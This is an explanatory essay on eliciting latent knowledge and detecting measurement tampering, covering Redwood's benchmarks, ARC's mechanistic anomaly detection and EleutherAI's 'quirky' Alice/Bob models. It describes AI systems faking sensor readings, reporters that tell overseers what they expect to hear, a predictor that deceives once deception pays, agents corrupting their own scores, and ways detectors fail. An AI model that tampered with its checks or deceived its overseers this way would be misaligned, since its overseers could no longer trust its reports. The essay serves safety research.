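Primes are not a real instance of the problem, because better tests exist. The Rabin-Miller test, for example, also checks smaller powers. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ or 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. The square of 67 is 4,489, which leaves 1. When the divisor is prime, only remainders of 1 and −1 have squares that leave 1, so 561 can't be prime.

Christiano worries that training might find the Fermat test and never find a better one. The better tests are more complex, and he sees no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test. People had the Fermat test but no better one until the 1970s. He would be more optimistic if someone could find a short instruction for turning the Fermat test into a correct one, such as which parts to randomise. Learning the better test might then be no harder than learning the original.

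He knows of no computation with two clearly distinct causes that nobody can efficiently tell apart. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because it is hard to search for a counterexample before anyone has defined "distinct". A law that distinct causes can always be told apart efficiently, in every computation, would also have striking consequences for number theory and other fields. He guesses there is a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is true and strong enough to rule out undetectable tampering.

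If the claim is false, better training of the reporter won't help, because no efficient reporter could give honest answers even if engineers found a way to reward them. Studying the predictor's internal workings would fail for the same reason. Breaking the question into smaller ones that people can check would also fail if the best plans depended on an opaque predictor. The likely result might then be a safe system that can't compete with unsafe ones.

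Besides the earlier ideas of hardening the sensors and detecting a planner that deliberately tampers with them, Christiano hopes to show that the AI systems people worry about know what is really happening. This would require defining knowledge and then checking that a given system has it. For example, researchers could monitor how hard it is for a system to answer questions about the world honestly, and treat increasing difficulty as a warning.

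A diamond may be easier to deal with than a prime. Christiano suggests that being prime may be more like a raw fact, with little internal structure for a predictor to represent. A theft has a lot of structure, since someone has to make a false picture, put it in place and carry the diamond out. A predictor that works through these steps would contain many intermediate results for a reporter to use, but one that had only learned which actions usually lead to good footage might not. Christiano finds the idea that a system could tamper without knowing it extremely weird, but he doesn't want to dismiss it by saying that the system did nothing wrong. People would be harmed either way, and he thinks "knowledge" is too vague a word to justify ignoring the case.

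He also thinks that even if the claim is false, people may be able to manage the problem for a long time, perhaps even with systems well beyond human ability.

### Knowledge in a causal diagram

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines some of these informal ideas using *causal influence diagrams*, which represent a situation as variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are facts about the world, some are an agent's decisions, and some are its rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees that variable before deciding.

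One of their examples is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the AI nor its developers observe it directly. The main definitions are:

- A variable is *latent* for an agent if the agent doesn't directly observe it when deciding. What matters here is whether it is latent for the people asking the questions.
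- A *training strategy* consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that outputs an agent.
- An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best policy whatever changes occur in the probabilities that govern its environment.
- An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world.
- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most likely.

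A football referee can be honest without being truthful. He might trust linesmen who are right 99% of the time and sometimes be misled, because he lacks information. Or he might have perfect linesmen but wrongly believe that someone has bribed them, in which case he has a false model of the situation.

One theorem shows that if an agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so its honest answers are also truthful. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent which performs almost perfectly under every change must have learned an almost accurate causal model. As the agent's performance approaches the optimum, the errors in its beliefs shrink towards zero, so it eventually gives the true value a probability above one half, which makes that value its best guess.

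This looks like a proof of the premise, but its assumptions leave out the difficult cases:

- The agent's reward has to depend on the state of the world in a suitable way. Once the sensors are cut off, a reward for accurate footage no longer depends on where the diamond is.
- The decision must not affect the reward by changing the world. A reporter that only answers questions may satisfy this, but a system that operates the vault's doors doesn't.
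- The agent's model must have the same variables as the world. A lazy predictor that uses one variable for a real diamond and then for an imaginary one doesn't fit this description.
- Agents must make the best possible use of their models. Christiano's question is about what a system can work out with limited computation, so this assumption sets it aside.

### What the impossibility results rule out

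The other main theorems concern training, and they apply even if the agent knows the answer. An *evaluator*, which may be a person or some other mechanism, rewards the agent whenever its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. The paper calls an agent an *evaluation simulator* if it says what the evaluator would believe. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

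Suppose first that the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, meaning that the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because it gets more reward by matching the mistakes. The viewer's ten wrong labels in the earlier example of 10,000 nights are learnable mistakes. If a tired viewer instead pressed the wrong button at random now and then, the agent couldn't predict the errors and might still do best by answering honestly.

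Suppose the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some situation outside it. Rewarding truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator then favour the same behaviour throughout training. If the training strategy is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it may produce any of them, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

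This is a precise form of the argument Christiano and colleagues gave in 2021, and it covers any kind of evaluator. The theorem depends mostly on indifference. If a strategy could output any capable agent, and one of those agents is dishonest, it follows almost immediately that the strategy could output the dishonest one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and it is consistent with a strategy that nearly always produces an honest agent.

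The title is therefore stronger than the result, which is only that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty. The result doesn't rule out strategies that prefer one capable agent to another because of how it works inside. The penalties on a reporter's complexity or computing time would be such strategies if they reliably favoured the direct translator. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest training with feedback from tools that examine a model's internal workings. They also call for experiments on models with hidden knowledge and on whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones. The theorems don't cover the possibility that Christiano's efficient check doesn't exist, in which case the tools would have nothing to find.

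### Questions with and without a clear answer

The assumption that people and the AI system share the same variables also hides a problem about meaning. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be to a question about something that has no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

Even so, many questions have clear answers, and Christiano and colleagues only require the system to get those right. Suppose a system describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a chair. If someone asks whether the chair in the room is the one they sat on a minute ago, the system should still say yes when nothing has happened to the chair. If someone has secretly replaced it with an identical-looking copy, answering yes is plainly wrong.

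If someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time, or the diamond one atom at a time, it is unclear whether it is still the same object. But it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Christiano and colleagues therefore care less about whether two things count as the same than about why they look the same. In the vault, the owner would ask why the diamond on the screen looks like yesterday's. The answer depends on whether the diamond sat there all night or someone chose a copy for its appearance, however one defines "the same diamond."

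Questions about causes can also replace questions about borderline objects. If an AI system builds a strawberry out of atoms, it may be unclear whether the result is a strawberry, but much clearer whether it grew on a strawberry plant and whether that plant grew from the seed of another. The owner could trace this history back to a plant that existed before the AI system did anything unusual. If the system's only account of some step is that something happened which people wouldn't understand, that is enough to distinguish this strawberry from one picked in a field.

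People's own concepts may also be wrong. Suppose ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people asking why believe that bad air, or "miasma", causes disease. The system may say that miasma was present, because the word stands for whatever really causes such outbreaks. If someone poisoned the guests, the same answer would be wrong. The boundaries here are vague, and Christiano and colleagues would never accept a dispute about miasma as a compelling counterexample to a proposal.

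They think getting clear cases right may be enough for safety. If things are going well, it is obvious whether people are alive and healthy, so a future where this is unclear has already gone wrong. An owner could apply the same rule to plans by rejecting any that leave the answer about the diamond in doubt.

But this limited aim leaves some interference undetected. Suppose someone asks Bob for a random number, and tiny machines in his brain influence him to say seven. People expect no explanation beyond chance, so Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the answer to why he said it. If the machines instead made him say that Paris is the capital of France, the answer that he learned it at school would be plainly wrong, because people do have an idea of how he normally recalls such facts. A plan that worked only through influences people attribute to chance would therefore go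 undetected by the questions. For manipulation of this kind, Christiano and colleagues rely on comparing possible futures, as in the paperclip example.

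## Detecting normal-looking readings that have an abnormal cause

To question the predictor, an owner needs an honest reporter and the right list of questions. A more modest approach is to skip the questions and use a detector that examines how the predictor arrived at a good-looking forecast and raises an alarm if it got there in an unusual way. Forecast frames normally show a diamond because the predictor models light bouncing off a diamond. If something else produces the same frames, the owner can reject the plan without finding out what it is.

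### Trusted and untrusted cases

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, stated the task precisely and built tests for it. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, describe each case with three things:

- an input *x*, which describes a situation and the actions taken in it
- several yes-or-no readings, *m*₁ to *m*ₖ
- a yes-or-no fact *y*, which the readings are supposed to measure

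In the vault, *x* would be the plan, the readings might be whether each camera shows a diamond, and *y* is whether the diamond is there. The cases are divided into a *trusted set* and an *untrusted set*. In the trusted set, people understand the actions well enough to know that nobody tampered with anything, so every reading equals *y*. The untrusted set covers a wider range of harder cases, and some of its readings are false, but nobody knows which ones.

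A case where all the readings are good is a *real positive* if *y* is true and a *fake positive* if *y* is false. The detector has to tell these apart. Its builders start from a model that predicts the readings well in both sets, including the false ones. They may use the inputs, the readings and which set each case belongs to, but they may use *y* in the untrusted set only to grade the detector.

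A split between trusted and untrusted cases could arise naturally if an AI system first learns by imitating people, whose actions other people can follow, and then trains for better readings until its actions become hard to understand. Cases from the first stage would be trusted and later ones untrusted.

The trusted set contains no labelled tampering, which makes the task harder. Roger and colleagues think this is realistic, because people could label tampering only by relying on another reading, and the method should work even when someone can fake that reading too. In the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "all the readings look good" are always true together, so a detector trained only on that set could learn either one. The same ambiguity makes a human simulator and a direct translator look identical in training.

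The main score is the *AUROC*, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

All the methods Redwood tested work on the model's prediction of the readings, so an owner could apply them before the plan runs.

### Four sets of text

The benchmark uses text instead of video.

| Dataset | Input | Readings | Fact to detect | Trusted cases |
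|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program | Three printed properties of the vault | Whether the diamond is still in it | Programs built from simple actions |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI told to earn a sum of money | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records | Whether the account holds the money | Stories in very simple English |
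| Text properties | A text and a list of rules for revising it | Whether the revised text has happy emotions, predictions and a film reference | Whether the last rule applies | Texts with rules that don't imitate the last one |
| Function correctness | A task, some tests and a program | The result of each test | Whether the program is correct | Programs of four lines or fewer |

In the diamond programs, the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code, and the program then prints the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and a description of its contents. In one fake positive, the protector makes the vault always report a diamond's shine, rewrites its description to mention a diamond, and adds a rock as hard as a diamond. The robber then takes the diamond, but all three readings still indicate a diamond.

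The researchers wrote 29 easy and 76 hard templates for such actions by hand, and made sure the easy ones never produce a fake positive. Each version of the dataset has 5,000 trusted programs, half of them with the diamond safe, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 8,000 are real positives, 2,000 are fake positives, 7,000 have only bad readings, and 3,000 have both good and bad readings.

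The function dataset is closest to the checks that AI agents already face. In one example, a program that should add two numbers instead doubles the first. Its two tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so it passes both.

GPT-4 generated the stories, their readings and their "true" outcomes because running real audits would have cost too much. In one fake positive, the AI plans to copy the bank's website, trick the auditor into visiting the copy, and invent voices for nonexistent customers.

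### How the techniques work

Roger and colleagues took language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and trained them to predict each reading and whether all the readings would be good. They then looked inside the models for signs of tampering. Most of their techniques use a *probe*, a small classifier that computes a score from a network's internal numbers.

They compared the techniques with three simple methods. The first trains the whole model on trusted cases only. The second trains it on the readings from both sets and uses its confidence that all the readings will be good, since it may be less confident when there is tampering. The third trains a probe on that second model using trusted cases.

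The more elaborate techniques are:

1. *Probing for evidence of tampering.* Cases with a mixture of good and bad readings usually involve a failed attempt at tampering. The probe learns to separate them from trusted cases, and the researchers hope that it will also react to successful tampering. In the diamond dataset, it trains on 3,000 mixed programs and 5,000 trusted ones.
2. *Dirtiness probing.* The probe learns to separate trusted cases with good readings from untrusted cases with good readings. The untrusted group contains both real and fake positives, but the fake ones may look stranger, so the probe may be more confident about them.
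3. *Probing after concept erasure.* The researchers take the model's average internal state for untrusted cases with all-good readings and subtract the average for the other untrusted cases. They remove this direction from every internal state, which hides whether the readings look good. They then train a probe on trusted cases to predict good readings from what remains, which may be information about the diamond itself.
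4. *Exclusion fine-tuning.* The model keeps learning to predict individual readings in every case. But it learns to predict "all the readings are good" only from trusted cases and from untrusted cases with at least one bad reading. Training therefore never rewards it for giving that verdict on a fake positive.

As a ceiling, the researchers trained another probe using the true answers in the untrusted set, which a real owner would not have.

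### Scores on the four datasets

On the diamond programs, all four techniques beat the simple methods. Probing for evidence scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. On the stories, the three probing techniques helped and exclusion fine-tuning did badly. On the text properties, only the evidence and dirtiness probes beat the simple methods, and on the function dataset no technique did. The model was also worst at predicting the readings on the function dataset, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual readings, compared with 0.97 on the diamond programs.

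For both the diamond programs and the stories, Roger and colleagues write in one place that the best techniques almost match the ceiling and in another that none comes close.

A detector with a score of 0.93 would help an owner who picks at random from the plans it accepts. Suppose its outputs for honest and tampering plans follow bell curves of the same width. If the owner sets the threshold to catch 95% of tampering plans, the detector also rejects about a third of the honest ones. In the example of a million plans, about 6,700 honest plans and 5 tampering plans remain, so a random pick has about a 0.07% chance of tampering, compared with 1% without the detector. But a planner that runs the top-rated plan would still choose one of the five tampering plans, as it did when the owner added a second camera.

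The owner would have to set that threshold without knowing which plans tampered. On the diamond programs, the researchers set it by fitting two bell curves to the scores of all the cases with good readings. They aimed to miss 5% of the fakes and missed 3.8% with the evidence probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. They expect this to be harder on real data, where the scores of real or fake positives may form several clusters.

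Some tests suggest that the techniques work for shallow reasons. Replacing the programming keywords and symbols with random letters barely changed the scores, so the models were probably relying more on patterns in the data than on any understanding of code. A simplified version of exclusion fine-tuning, which doesn't train on the individual readings of the untrusted positive cases, scored 0.90 on the diamond programs, against 0.89 for the full method. This casts doubt on the original explanation of why the method works.

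The most worrying result is that the evidence probe failed on a variant of the stories in which the text states whether the auditor will see evidence of tampering. The researchers suspect that the probe learned whether the overseer would find evidence instead of whether tampering took place, which would make it a small human simulator. Training an entire model to detect evidence, starting from its original weights, worked much better, and some versions scored between 0.90 and 0.95.

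### Why tampering may be easier to catch than other mistakes

The Redwood researchers treat this task as a special case of *weak-to-strong generalisation*, in which a capable AI system learns from a less capable supervisor. OpenAI studied the general case by training large models on labels produced by small ones. Some of its methods encourage the large model to be confident in its own answers, in the hope that it represents the truth more prominently than the supervisor's mistakes. But a model trained on human writing may represent what people believe more prominently than what is true.

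In the narrower task, the readings are good enough to reveal the truth unless someone corrupts them, so the detector doesn't have to correct a supervisor's honest mistakes. Roger and colleagues also point to two features of tampering that a detector might use:

- Failed tampering tends to leave traces. If a plan fakes one camera's feed but not the other's, the two disagree. A failed attempt at honest protection usually just leads to bad readings all round.
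- Successful tampering has to reproduce the way readings normally agree with each other, but it does so by a different route. Two cameras usually agree because both film the same diamond, whereas two faked feeds agree because somebody made them match.

Redwood's techniques need readings with more than one bit of information. Video from a single camera may be enough, because a face or a diamond has to look consistent from frame to frame.

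Both features have limits. Some kinds of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail. In the text and function datasets, mixed readings often occur without tampering, which Roger and colleagues think makes those datasets less realistic. The detector also can't easily distinguish a plan that tampers with the cameras from one that stops a robber from tampering with them, because in both cases somebody tried to tamper and a slightly different outcome would have left evidence.

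Critics have questioned how much the benchmark would achieve. One reviewer found the line between this kind of tampering and other ways of exploiting a score too blurred, and doubted that people could build reliable, redundant readings for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do. Roger and colleagues concede a version of this. For example, if people can't recognise good research until someone has solved the whole problem, even a perfect tampering detector won't reveal that an AI system is producing poor work.

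Another critic objected to training an AI system to avoid a detector's alarms. The critic argued that if tampering was the best strategy before, the best strategy afterwards will probably have most of the same effects but fall just outside what the detector recognises. The Redwood researchers replied that tampering should look clearly different inside the model, so a fixed technique might be enough. Their datasets can't settle this, because they contain fixed examples and no AI system trying to evade detection.

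### Checking whether the usual explanation still applies

Redwood's probes look for correlates of tampering. The Alignment Research Center proposed something more ambitious, which it calls *mechanistic anomaly detection*. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post from 2022, describes it with the vault:

1. Collect cases in which the predictor forecasts a safe diamond and the diamond really was safe.
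2. Find an explanation, π, of why this predictor's calculations produce such forecasts. It has to account for a very specific pattern, because millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras agree about it, and it stays the same over time.
3. When the predictor forecasts a safe diamond for a new plan, check whether π explains this forecast too.

The explanation has to come from the predictor's weights and the kinds of input it receives. Noting that engineers trained the predictor to match reality is not enough, because that applies equally to accurate forecasts of tampered footage.

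Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The diamond normally looks the same from frame to frame because its atoms stay where they are. In the robbery, the picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light in the same way. The usual explanation doesn't cover this case. It would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica, because the diamond's atoms normally stay put under small disturbances, and the swap is a large disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement. ARC suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason, people could define whatever the robber did as "not stealing the diamond".

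Let *f*(*x*) be how strongly the predictor forecasts a safe diamond for input *x*, and let E[*f*] be the average of *f* over the trusted cases. For a new input *x*\*, the detector estimates how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the mechanisms that explain the ordinary variation in *f* over the trusted cases. If something else accounts for most of the difference, it raises an alarm.

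Detecting abnormal causes differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs. The detector should flag a routine-looking plan that relies on a new trick, but not a bizarre plan that protects the diamond in the normal way.

The method lacks a definition of "explanation". A predictor that simulates physics in detail may be too complicated for anyone to prove that diamonds stay in place in its simulation, so ARC was looking for weaker arguments that further evidence could overturn. In 2022 it divided its effort about equally among defining such arguments, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them for real models. It thought there was a good chance that the last task would be impossible. The method also works only if an efficient check can distinguish the causes of the real forecast from those of the faked one, and Christiano's example of prime numbers casts doubt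 on that.

ARC hoped the same detector would catch a predictor that deceives people on purpose. Such a predictor might forecast video accurately throughout training because it expects accuracy to keep it in use, then give false forecasts once it could gain by them. Both behaviours use the same knowledge of the world, so the detector would have to flag that a decision to mislead had begun to cause the changes in the predictor's forecasts.

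### Models that answer as Alice or as Bob

Researchers at EleutherAI, which studies openly available AI models, built a way to test simpler detectors without waiting for ARC's explanations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the question contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contains the name Bob. For example, when the name is Bob, the models judge whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether it lies east of Greenwich, so they put Sydney in the north and New York in the south. The researchers trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

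The trusted set is made up of easy questions addressed to Alice. Hard questions addressed to Bob represent the cases an owner worries about, where the output is wrong and people can't check it.

Mallen and colleagues first tested whether the models still represented the right answer when speaking as Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best kind of probe scored 0.79. Probes that had learned Bob's answers scored about 0.53 and probes with the correct labels in Alice's setting scored 0.87, so the best kind recovered about 75% of the gap. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those in the later layers sometimes tracked the model's upcoming output instead.

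In the vault, the corresponding result would be a reporter that is trained only on easy, honest cases and still answers questions about tampered footage correctly. But the quirky models learned to give correct answers when the prompt named Alice, so their training favored keeping a representation of those answers.

The researchers built the detector by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the probes' outputs from all the layers, using only Alice's easy questions. They then scored each new question by its distance from the distribution's centre, allowing for how the outputs normally vary together. Averaged over the datasets, these scores separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the probe. The separation was nearly perfect on most tasks. The AUROC was lowest on three tasks, at 0.69 to 0.90, and on those the models behaved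 much the same whether the question was Alice's or Bob's.

### A harder test with more names

These scores may have been inflated because every trusted question contained the same name, so a detector could do well just by flagging any other name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) gave the models 16 names for characters that behave like Alice and 16 for characters that behave like Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with other names of both kinds. Detection improved only on modular addition, and it became much worse on many tasks.

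They tested two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. In one setting, the detectors had only the trusted data, which is like trying to catch tampering the first time it happens. In the other, they also had the test questions without labels, which is like improving a detector after tampering has begun. The first setting matters more for the vault, because the owner may lose the diamond the first time.

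| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best detector, trusted data only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Best detector, with unlabelled test questions | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Addition, average of detectors | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication, average of detectors | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations, average of detectors | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews, average of detectors | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but was close to guessing on several other tasks. Part of the reason is that Llama never properly learned Bob's mistakes on some of those tasks, which left nothing to detect. But it did learn them for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still failed. The population questions were also flawed, because the correct answer was always "yes" in the trusted set and always "no" for the Alice-like questions in the test. Unlike Llama's detectors, Mistral's worked despite this flaw.

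Using many detectors at once would probably not help much. Detectors based on the models' internal states gave almost the same scores as each other across tasks and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. The most important factor was whether the internal states for Alice-like and Bob-like questions already formed separate clusters. A second family of detectors, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, agreed less with the first, but simply combining the two didn't improve the results.

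A probe trained to separate common misconceptions from true statements averaged only 0.64 on Mistral. Similar probes had worked much better on "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when given a trigger. Probes that detect one kind of artificial misbehaviour may therefore not detect another.

The detectors also did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where they differ. This fits the aim of flagging unusual causes whether or not the outcome is bad. An owner would get an alarm, and would probably want one, for a plan that falsifies the camera feed but leaves the diamond in place.

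Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful as weak detectors when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better tests. They compared only two models, so they were unsure whether the poor results on Llama reflect a general trend of detection getting harder as models become more capable.

More recent work still relies on this kind of test. *MechELK* (2026) describes a method for finding knowledge inside Llama 3 and Mistral models, and evaluates it on quirky models and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods. Its measures include how often the method detects hidden knowledge and how often it raises a false alarm. METR and others have now recorded many less artificial cases, in which software agents corrupted or bypassed their own scoring. In 2023, Redwood's researchers had asked for tests in which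 the AI system does the tampering itself, because the system must then understand the trick well enough to carry it out.

### What a video version would need

The vault's owner would want a benchmark whose readings are frames of video. Redwood's requirements carry over fairly directly:

- A predictor that takes a plan as well as past footage, and forecasts tampered frames accurately. The detector can't find the cause of a forecast that the predictor gets wrong.
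- Access to the predictor's internal states.
- A hidden record of what really happened in each clip, for grading the detector. A simulator can supply this.
- Tampering that sometimes fails, such as a photograph that slips off the lens or a trick that fools only one of two cameras. The probe for evidence of tampering learns from these cases.
- Unusual plans that honestly succeed, so that a detector can't score well by flagging everything unfamiliar.
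- A planner that searches for plans the detector will miss.

Robotics groups already have suitable video models and simulators, but the robot studies described earlier include no tampering.

The Redwood and EleutherAI tests all use text. The design closest to the vault is a toy world that ARC proposed in 2022 as a project for other researchers. A robot moves around a grid with walls, a diamond and rocks of various colours and weights, and it can push the diamond and the rocks. The diamond starts on a plate that reports the weight on top of it, and two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. After 200 steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. A model learns to predict the readings of all three sensors from the starting position and the robot's actions.

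The robot can protect the diamond by trapping the robber. It can also push diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight onto the plate. The detector has to tell these plans apart when the predicted readings are identical.

Each camera in this world reports only a colour, so the setup is still far from video. ARC also expected the toy version to be fairly easy, because a human simulator would have no particular advantage and training a classifier to tell the cases apart should work. ARC was more interested in whether a detector could succeed by checking explanations, which it expected to be difficult even on the grid.
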